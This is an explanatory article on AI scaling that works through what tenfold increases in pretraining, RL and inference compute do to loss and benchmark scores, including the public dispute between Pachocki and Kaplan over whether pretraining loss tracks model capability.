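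The table shows the prediction error for a developer whose last model used 3e25 FLOP, a little more than GPT-4, and whose next one uses 3e26. It gives results with the original constants and with those from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. Their result differs mainly because the software behind the original fit stopped before reaching the best solution, as the original team confirmed.

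| | Original constants | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Best model size at 3e25 FLOP | 245 billion parameters | 548 billion parameters |
| Best amount of data at 3e25 FLOP | 20 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens |
| Reducible loss, 3e25 → 3e26 | 0.122 → 0.085 | 0.078 → 0.052 |
| Total loss, 3e25 → 3e26 | 1.815 → 1.779 | 1.895 → 1.869 |
| Fall in total loss | 2.0% | 1.4% |
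| Fall in reducible loss | 30% | 34% |

The two versions give fairly similar percentages for the reducible loss that disappears, but different starting amounts. The model sizes they recommend also differ by a factor of more than two, even though both versions describe the same experiments. The refit describes those experiments better, and it is also the one that matches the 20 tokens per parameter DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

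Both versions are long extrapolations. Chinchilla was trained with 5.76e23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the starting point here, and most of the runs behind the formula were far smaller. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict larger runs in the original data from smaller ones. The predictions were poor, and the errors grew with the gap in compute between the two.

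### Why a fall of 2% can still matter

A 2% fall in prediction error looks like a very poor return on ten times the money. With the original constants, the typical probability of the right token rises only from 16.3% to 16.9%.

But this is an average over all tokens, and predictions for most of them can't have improved much. The old model already got some tokens right, and others are too unpredictable for any model to do much better than guess. If the whole gain of 0.037 fell on one token in a hundred, the new model would give those tokens about 40 times the probability that the old model did. They might be the next step in a proof or the right variable in a program. We can't tell from the formula whether the gains are this concentrated.

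Gundlach and colleagues express a difference in loss as the number of tokens of ordinary text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts the text better, with a 5% chance of error. That number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For the two models in the example, it is about 70 tokens with the original constants and 100 with the refit, so a short paragraph would be enough.

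From the models' sizes and training data, the formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is lower than Gopher's by 0.046 with the original constants and by 0.026 with the refit. For the tenfold step in the example, it predicts reductions of 0.037 and 0.026, about the same as the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. This is only a rough guide to what the tenfold step would do, since the same fall in loss may lead to different abilities at a different starting point.

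The gains also shrink with each tenfold step. With the original constants, the next two lower the loss by 0.026 and 0.018. Gundlach and colleagues argue from this that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They are less sure that the argument applies to models that learn from RL or from their own output, because it assumes every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of text.

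### The unknown floor

The usual reply to "only 2%" is to look at the reducible loss, which is the distance between a model's loss and the floor. Kaplan and colleagues argued for this with a thought experiment. If random tokens were added to every test text, every model's loss would rise by the same amount. The percentage differences between models would shrink, although no model had become any worse. The reducible loss is therefore a more meaningful measure than the total.

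Nobody knows where the floor is. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of it, E, has a standard error of 0.03, and their formula has only 0.052 of reducible loss left at 3e26 FLOP. Their main fit leaves out five runs that had very little data for their size. Including them raises the floor to 1.89, above the total loss the main fit predicts at 3e26 FLOP.

A different formula can move the floor much further. In the Chinchilla formula, adding data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found at Meta that this isn't quite true: increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects would suggest. They added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

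L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When they fitted both formulas to the same Meta training runs, the Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 1.75 and theirs gave 1.14. Their formula predicted the held-out runs better, but they don't claim to have found the true floor. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they can't tell from the data whether the floor is high, or low and approached more slowly.

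With k in the formula, the exponent for compute becomes k × αβ/(α+β), and on these runs ten times the compute removes 21% of the reducible loss, against 31% with the Chinchilla formula. But the reducible loss is now much larger, so the new formula predicts a larger absolute drop when both fits are extended to the step from 3e25 to 3e26 FLOP: about 0.09, against 0.04 with the old one. Neither number deserves much trust, because the runs behind the fits used less than 1e21 FLOP each, far below that range. Still, the comparison shows that "30% of the reducible loss" means little unless one also knows the loss floor used to calculate it.

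### Newer estimates of the exponents

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are much the same for all current language models. In their theory, the exponents depend on general features of the design, such as the function that turns a model's output into probabilities, while the data and architectural details only change coefficients like A and B. They derive an exponent of 1/3 for both size and data, which gives 1/6 for compute. Ten times the compute would then remove 32% of the reducible loss, which is between the two figures in the table. Their formula fits the Chinchilla data well, but they present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

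Others doubt the fitting methods. Many developers use a shortcut to find the best model size for a given compute budget. They train models of several sizes on that budget and fit a parabola to the losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that the parabola introduces systematic errors into the exponents.

A developer can predict its own next run more easily than an outsider with a general formula can, because it can keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fit a curve to compute alone. Videau and colleagues tested this on 112 of the more expensive runs in a public dataset. Near the best ratio, such curves were off by 0.8% of the loss on average, while a single Chinchilla formula for all the runs was off by 3.5%. That 3.5% is larger than the effect of ten times the compute in the example, although part of the error would cancel in the difference between two predictions.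 The losses OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own models don't help determine the formula's constants, because total loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

### When the prediction fails

#### Too little new data

Ten times the compute calls for a bit more than three times the text. In the example, that means 28 trillion tokens with the refit and 71 trillion with the original constants. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At those rates, the amount of text grows by about 5% in the time compute takes to grow tenfold.

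A developer with no new text can put all the extra compute into a larger model. In the Chinchilla formula, the first tenfold increase still removes 25% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% if the developer also had more text. The next tenfold increase removes only 15%, because the data term doesn't shrink. These figures may be optimistic, since the formula is least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance.

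The alternative is to train on the same text several times. The original formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, assumes that the model sees each token once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that it treats a repeated example like a new one and can't represent overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to measure this effect and added a penalty for it to the formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats and to the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. The first few repeats still help, but beyond some point another pass makes the model worse, and the compute is better spent on a larger model with fewer passes. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the best choice under the original formula was 700 million parameters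 and ten passes. Under the new formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes for the same compute, and the resulting model had a clearly lower loss.

Better training methods can get more from the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that, with standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Larger models did better again when they raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorizing, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They estimated that combining this with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. Liu and Gore suggest that pretraining is limited mainly by the number of training steps, so reusing text could keep lowering the loss once there is enough good, varied text. All of these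 experiments are tiny by frontier standards, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to trillions of tokens.

#### Models made small for cheap use

The formula's split is the best one for training, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text. Kim and colleagues note that developers train on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio.

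This hardly changes the prediction if the old and new models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and ten times the compute still removes about 30% of the reducible loss. It matters when the ratio changes. Suppose the old model used 3e25 FLOP with the best split between parameters and tokens, and the new one uses 3e26 at 2,000 tokens per parameter. The new model then has only about 160 billion parameters, fewer than the old one. Its loss is still 0.027 lower than the old model's with the original constants, but only 0.006 lower with the refit. In that case, the company has used almost all of the tenfold increase to make the model cheaper to run, which may be an excellent commercial decision.

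#### Mixture-of-experts designs

The Chinchilla runs used dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends on the active parameters, but the inactive ones can still store useful knowledge. N in the formula could therefore mean the active parameters or the total, and constants fitted to dense models suit neither. A company that switches from a dense design to a mixture of experts can get a lower loss from the same compute. If it also increases compute, the formula would wrongly attribute that gain to scale. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs shrank as models grew, but they add that this work used a fixed number of training tokens and so may have underestimated the benefit.

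#### A changed recipe

A scaling law describes one way of training. Its constants change with new data, a new architecture or a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and frontier developers usually change at least one of these between models. The effect can be large, as in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), where the start-up matched the loss of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute.

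Magic also published losses for runs of four sizes with its current recipe, which are rare measurements of real steps of roughly ten times in compute. It measures loss in bits per byte of text, so only the percentages, not the totals, are comparable with those above.

| Test text | About 1e21 FLOP | About 1e22 | About 1e23 | About 1e24 | Fall at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 4.0% |
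| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 5.9% |
| Solutions to math problems | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 9.3% |

The Chinchilla formula with its original constants predicts that a tenfold step at about this level of compute will lower the loss by about 4%. That matches the result for code, but the loss on math solutions fell more than twice as much. On all three kinds of text, the last step lowered the loss by less than half as much as the step before it, while the formula predicts about 70% as much. Magic labels its runs only by order of magnitude, so the steps may not have been equal, and four runs are too few to tell whether the curve is flattening.

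## Whether lower prediction error means a more capable model

A developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well, but the forecast matters to people outside the company only if a model with lower loss is also more capable. Since November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief science officer have disagreed in public about how closely capability follows loss, using figures that both companies had previously kept secret.

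### Pachocki's case for loss

In an essay OpenAI published on November 22, Jakub Pachocki argued that a model gets its abilities from pretraining. A developer first trains a very good predictor of text without knowing everything it will be able to do. Prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw out the abilities the developer wants. If that is right, the quality of the predictor is the main thing to track. OpenAI has tracked it for years using log-perplexity, another name for loss.

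Pachocki linked values of prediction error to particular abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI later built its reasoning models on that ability. Models below 0.8 made large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities of this kind between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

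If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. All three are far above the 16% in the previous section's example, at least partly because OpenAI measures its loss on code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own codebase that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most today, and he concedes that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

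This choice leaves a gap in the argument because the most striking ability on the list is in mathematics, while the loss is measured on code. At the last step in Magic's training runs, the loss on math solutions fell more than twice as much as the loss on private code, so progress on one kind of text is only a rough guide to progress on another.

Pachocki also concedes four general limits:

- Developers use different test texts and different training data, which makes their losses hard to compare.
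- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable and leaves its loss unchanged.
- Nobody knows the floor. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach it, while each small fall brings a larger leap in intelligence.

The list of abilities was drawn up after they had appeared. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those values, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says in a comment quoted on thezvi that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which value. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in the same post that the correlation could exist simply because everything about these models keeps improving. The models of 2026 also had more RL and longer reasoning than those of 2023, and any quantity that improved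 steadily over those years would correlate with the new abilities about as well. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 is also a weak test, because it doesn't specify any ability that must appear.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection concerns what happens to the model afterwards. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures as 机器之心 reports them, and IT之家 gives the same ones for the first four models:

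| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o answers directly, whereas OpenAI used large amounts of RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good base model sets a minimum level of ability, and later training can add a great deal to it.

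This is strong evidence against using loss alone to rank finished models. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's main idea, because o3 has a worse base model than GPT-4.5 but had far more RL and can reason before it answers. Testing whether the base model matters requires models whose later training is as similar as possible. The closest pair in the table is GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points more, but it is also newer, and better fine-tuning may explain some of the difference.

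Anthropic's recent models are a better test. The company trained the seven below within a short period, presumably with fairly similar methods. Three of them are unreleased internal models.

| Claude model | Loss on Anthropic's test text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
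| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Seven models make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the other pair, Opus 5.5 scores higher than the August internal model despite its higher loss. This level of agreement is impressive for a measure that doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. However, sorting the models by age ranks them about as well, so Mowshowitz's doubt about whether the correlation is causal applies here too.

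It is much easier to predict from the loss which model will score higher than how much higher it will score. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by only 4.8 points. Rounding accounts for some of the difference but not all of it, since a fall of 0.002 could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003.

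Pachocki and Kaplan both consider loss useful and accept that it does not capture the gains from RL. Kaplan thinks it is a far better indicator of capability than total training compute, because better training methods lower the loss without adding any operations. They disagree mainly over Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a shared limit on development.

One of Kaplan's arguments in that quarrel also matters for interpreting a published loss. A developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it reduces the size of parameter updates at the end of pretraining, or by letting the test text differ in format from the training data. The finished model could be just as good after RL. A company that wanted to advertise its model could instead choose a test text on which its loss had fallen a lot.

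### Two accelerations that don't match

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data, with a break in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times and notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match.

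Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster around April 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. RL is the obvious explanation, since the leading developers turned to reasoning models at roughly that time. It is harder to explain why the much faster fall in loss in 2026 had so little visible effect.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered one hypothesis on December 5, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from writing a long answer. If the newer base models are better predictors but gain less from extra length, their scores will rise less than expected from their loss. METR published the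 idea as a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

Another argument would explain the fall in loss, but not why the benchmark scores failed to accelerate. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, in similar terms. Pachocki's account is compatible with this, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI doing the research. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it into 2027.

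From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the AECI score rose by 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 1.9 points for each 0.01, even though OpenAI presumably improved its RL in the meantime as well. Pachocki's remark about the floor implies the opposite trend, with each fall in loss now bringing a larger gain than before. The scores so far are only suggestive, because a point on such an index may not represent the same amount of ability at 170 as at 130. But they do show that an outsider can't predict the gain in score by multiplying the expected fall in loss by a constant.

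### Comparing losses between companies

According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 therefore don't show that Claude predicts text three times as well.

The difference in data is easy to understand: repetitive code has a lower loss than a difficult essay, whichever model reads it. The difference in units comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that makes longer tokens has fewer of them over which to spread the total error. One can correct for this by dividing by the length of the text instead:

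bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the loss into bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 per token and its tokens average four bytes, while another has a loss of 1.2 per token on the same text and its tokens average five bytes. The first model's loss is 0.361 bits per byte and the second's is 0.346. The second model is the better predictor, although its loss per token is 20% higher.

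Microsoft avoided both problems. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that OpenAI had let the company report a result on OpenAI's own test text, and that Microsoft's model used the same tokenizer. In the statement, which thezvi reproduces, Suleyman says MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls this access a special case and suggests that other companies will need to use bits per byte and a different shared test text. The result compares only the base models, so Microsoft's finished product could still be well behind GPT-5.6 Sol, or ahead of it, depending on the training that follows.

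A change of tokenizer can distort even a single company's curve. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to another with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published chart doesn't correct for this. If, for example, the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.859 on the old scale. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, so the switch would partly explain why OpenAI's curve looks flat there. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI has kept the same tokenizer since GPT-4o.

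Comparing the shapes of the two companies' loss curves is safer than comparing their heights, but it has a similar problem. Anthropic's loss fell by 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 16% from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest achievable loss is different for each test text, so these similar percentages could be quite unequal shares of the reduction that was possible, and they don't show that the two companies have improved their pretraining equally.

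### Why particular abilities are hard to predict

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not tell us what the model can do. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, few of which may matter for a given ability. A developer can address this by measuring the loss on the right answers to a set of test questions, but that still isn't enough to predict the model's score on those questions.

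A model's loss can fall without its test score rising. On a multiple-choice question, an old model might give the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 25%, so it chooses the wrong one. A better model might give them 30% and 35%. Its loss on this answer is much lower, 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it still gets the question wrong. If it had given the wrong option 28%, it would have answered correctly with exactly the same loss. Both outcomes are realistic, because a model learning a subject moves probability from irrelevant continuations to plausible ones, some of which are false. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss doesn't measure.

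Long tasks add a second difficulty. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that the model must get every step right, and that errors are independent. The table shows what happens as the error rate per step halves again and again:

| Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 73% |

The first column improves at a steady rate. Someone who saw only the second column would probably report that the ability appeared suddenly between the second and fourth rows. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model in the first row would most likely complete none, so its developer couldn't distinguish it from a model with no ability at all.

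Some of the surprise about new abilities therefore comes from how people measure them. If the test gave credit for each correct step, progress would look gradual and be easier to extrapolate. The jump is still real for users, who generally need the whole program to work or the whole proof to be correct. Real tasks are less strict than the example, because a good model can notice a mistake and correct it.

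A developer can sometimes predict a model's score on a test by first predicting how much probability the model will give to the right answers. Meta did this for Llama 3.1-405B on a benchmark of school science questions. It predicted the probability from small training runs, then used an S-shaped curve, fitted partly to its older models, to convert it into a percentage of correct answers. The predicted score was only slightly too low, although the final run used thousands of times as much compute as the small ones. The method works when smaller models already show some of the ability and someone knows the right answers.

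Open mathematics problems meet neither condition. Earlier models solved hardly any of them, so there was no curve to extend, and a developer can't measure the probability of a proof that nobody has written yet. OpenAI could have forecast a loss of 0.76 well in advance without having a good way to forecast what its mathematicians saw when they tried the model.

### Why a nearly solved test hides the gain

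On an easy benchmark the problem is the reverse: the model improves and the score barely moves. The improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla, roughly the size of a tenfold step in compute, raised the MMLU score from 60.0% to 67.6%. In terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones rose from 1.5 to about 2.1, a factor of 1.39. If another step of the same size always multiplied the odds by that factor, as it would on an S-shaped curve, the gain in points would depend heavily on where the model started:

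| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.6% | 7.6 | 19% |
| 80% | 84.8% | 4.8 | 24% |
| 90% | 92.6% | 2.6 | 26% |
| 95% | 96.4% | 1.4 | 27% |
| 98% | 98.6% | 0.6 | 28% |

If a company spends ten times as much on compute and its model's accuracy rises from 95% to 96.4%, the new model makes 28% fewer mistakes. That is a larger proportional improvement than a rise from 60% to 67.6%, which cuts mistakes by 19%. The difference can matter a lot in longer work. If 95% and 96.4% were the success rates for each step of a 20-step task, the share of tasks completed without an error would rise from 36% to 48%.

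The real gain near the top may be smaller than this. Large benchmarks usually contain some questions whose official answer is wrong or ambiguous, and no amount of compute will make a model match those answers reliably. At a score of 98%, these questions may be most of the ones the model still gets wrong. The practical solution is to compare the old and new models on a harder test, where both score somewhere in the middle.

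One of Pachocki's better arguments for loss is that it can be used to compare models from different generations. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's would make little sense for GPT-2. Comparing loss requires a fixed text that suits all of the models, and the tokenizer must stay the same.

### What a lower loss predicts

If a company really has used ten times the pretraining compute and lowered its loss, it is most reasonable to expect the new model to be better on average than its predecessor after similar later training. Anthropic's seven recent models support this, although they don't prove that the lower loss was the cause. The loss is a poor guide to how many benchmark points to expect or which new abilities will appear, and it can't show which of two companies has the better product when one has done much more RL.

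A developer could resolve most of the dispute by giving two base models with different losses the same later training and the same reasoning budget, then comparing the results. Released models come close to this experiment only by accident, because companies rarely change the base model without changing anything else.

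## Ten times more compute in reinforcement learning and in answering

A base model's scores can rise a great deal after pretraining ends. OpenAI's o3 scores far higher than GPT-4o, though their loss is almost the same, because the company added RL and let the model reason at length. Companies now also announce tenfold increases in the compute used for RL and for answering. Neither increase has the same cost or effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

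### Why the first tenfold increase is cheap

RL began as a very small part of training. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A developer can multiply an amount that small by ten and hardly notice the bill. Suppose that pretraining costs $100 million and stays the same, and that a dollar buys as much compute in RL as in pretraining:

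| RL before, as a share of pretraining | RL after | Extra cost | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $9 million | 1.09× |
| 10% | 100% | $90 million | 1.8× |
| 100% | 1,000% | $900 million | 5.5× |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these steps as ten times more RL. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the run's total compute by 9.2, and each one after that would multiply it by nearly ten.

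In practice, an operation costs more in RL than in pretraining. If it costs five times as much, as Grok 4's prices suggest, RL with 20% of pretraining's operations takes as much chip time as pretraining. Scaling up RL therefore becomes expensive sooner than a count of FLOP would suggest.

### What OpenAI and xAI claimed in 2025

When it launched o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The passage is about RL, so "training compute" presumably means RL compute. OpenAI didn't give the starting amount. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord suggests as an example that total training compute may have risen from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, which is the case in the table that needs the least extra compute.

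On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores 142.3 and o3 scores 146.8. OpenAI increased compute for both RL and reasoning, so the difference doesn't show how much each contributed. But OpenAI said that o3 did better than o1 at equal latency and cost, so longer answers can't explain all the improvement.

Three months later xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) described RL "at pretraining scale" on the company's 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute used before. Reports soon differed on what the multiple compared. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that it was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. R&D World reported that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba had claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model. xAI could only have guessed this, since its rivals keep their RL compute secret.

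R&D World also quoted Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2". He reached that figure by counting one tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But the first increase was in pretraining and the second was in RL, so multiplying them doesn't give the growth in total compute. If RL rose from 10% of pretraining to 100%, total compute grew only 1.8 times from Grok 3 to Grok 4. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 17 times the compute of Grok 2. Multiplying that by the sixfold gain in training efficiency that xAI reported gives about 100, but Musk didn't explain the figure that way.

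Grok 4 scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, a big improvement on Grok 3's 138.7, though the Grok 3 entry is probably for a version that answered without long reasoning. xAI also trained Grok 4, but not Grok 3, to use tools such as web search.

### The S-shaped curve

The most useful public evidence on what extra RL compute does comes from Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practiced math problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 training steps the model tried each of these 16 times. Its pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of RL compute C:

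R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling, the highest rate the model would reach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the amount of compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table shows how much of the possible gain a developer has obtained at each amount of compute:

| RL compute | Gain so far if B = 1 | Gain so far if B = 2 |
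|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 99.99% |

In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the best recipe. On that curve, ten times more RL compute could give the model half of the total improvement available from RL, or almost none of it, depending on how much the developer had already used.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the rest, up to 100,000. The prediction was close, but it covered only a doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

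The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, no amount of extra compute would have reached 0.61 under the old settings. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the model's progress at first but raised the ceiling. The base model also matters. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

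### Straight lines in 2026

Reports from 2026 often show a straight line instead, with every tenfold increase in RL compute adding the same number of points. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes such gains over thousands of training steps. Meta reported them for its Muse Spark model on training tasks, along with smooth improvement on held-out tasks.

These reports don't contradict the earlier study, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found them hard to tell apart. Continuing to step 350 nearly doubled the compute. A run trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, whereas one trained on math and coding began to flatten. Predictions from the fits were fairly reliable for math tests and less so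 for coding and planning. A company that publishes a straight line therefore hasn't shown that the next tenfold increase in compute will improve results as much as the last.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pretraining and RL together, using chess because it let them complete many full training runs. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on sample lines of play, and finally with RL on puzzles. Base models with different losses went through the same later training, so this is a small version of the experiment that could settle much of the argument between Pachocki and Kaplan. Lower pretraining loss was a very good predictor of a higher score after RL, and the prediction improved as RL compute increased. Each tenfold increase in RL also added more points for models that had seen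 more pretraining data. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on math.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share of the total rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The best share could be quite different for frontier models. If it is anywhere near this range, raising RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% is an obvious improvement, but raising it from 100% to 1,000% is a poor use of money that could have gone partly into a better base model.

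RL often makes a model more reliable without enabling it to solve many more problems. In the chess study, RL raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models the share solved within 16 attempts barely changed. Cheng and colleagues often found that RL on math raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. However, on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Meta also reported gains within 16 attempts, though it measured them on training data.

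### Ord's exchange rate

Ord compared RL with longer reasoning by measuring the slopes of OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, an American high school math competition. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. This is roughly 16 points per tenfold increase in RL and 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, so ten times more RL raises the score about as much as three times more reasoning. In a later chart, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL from o1 to o3, which is again about 16 points per tenfold increase.

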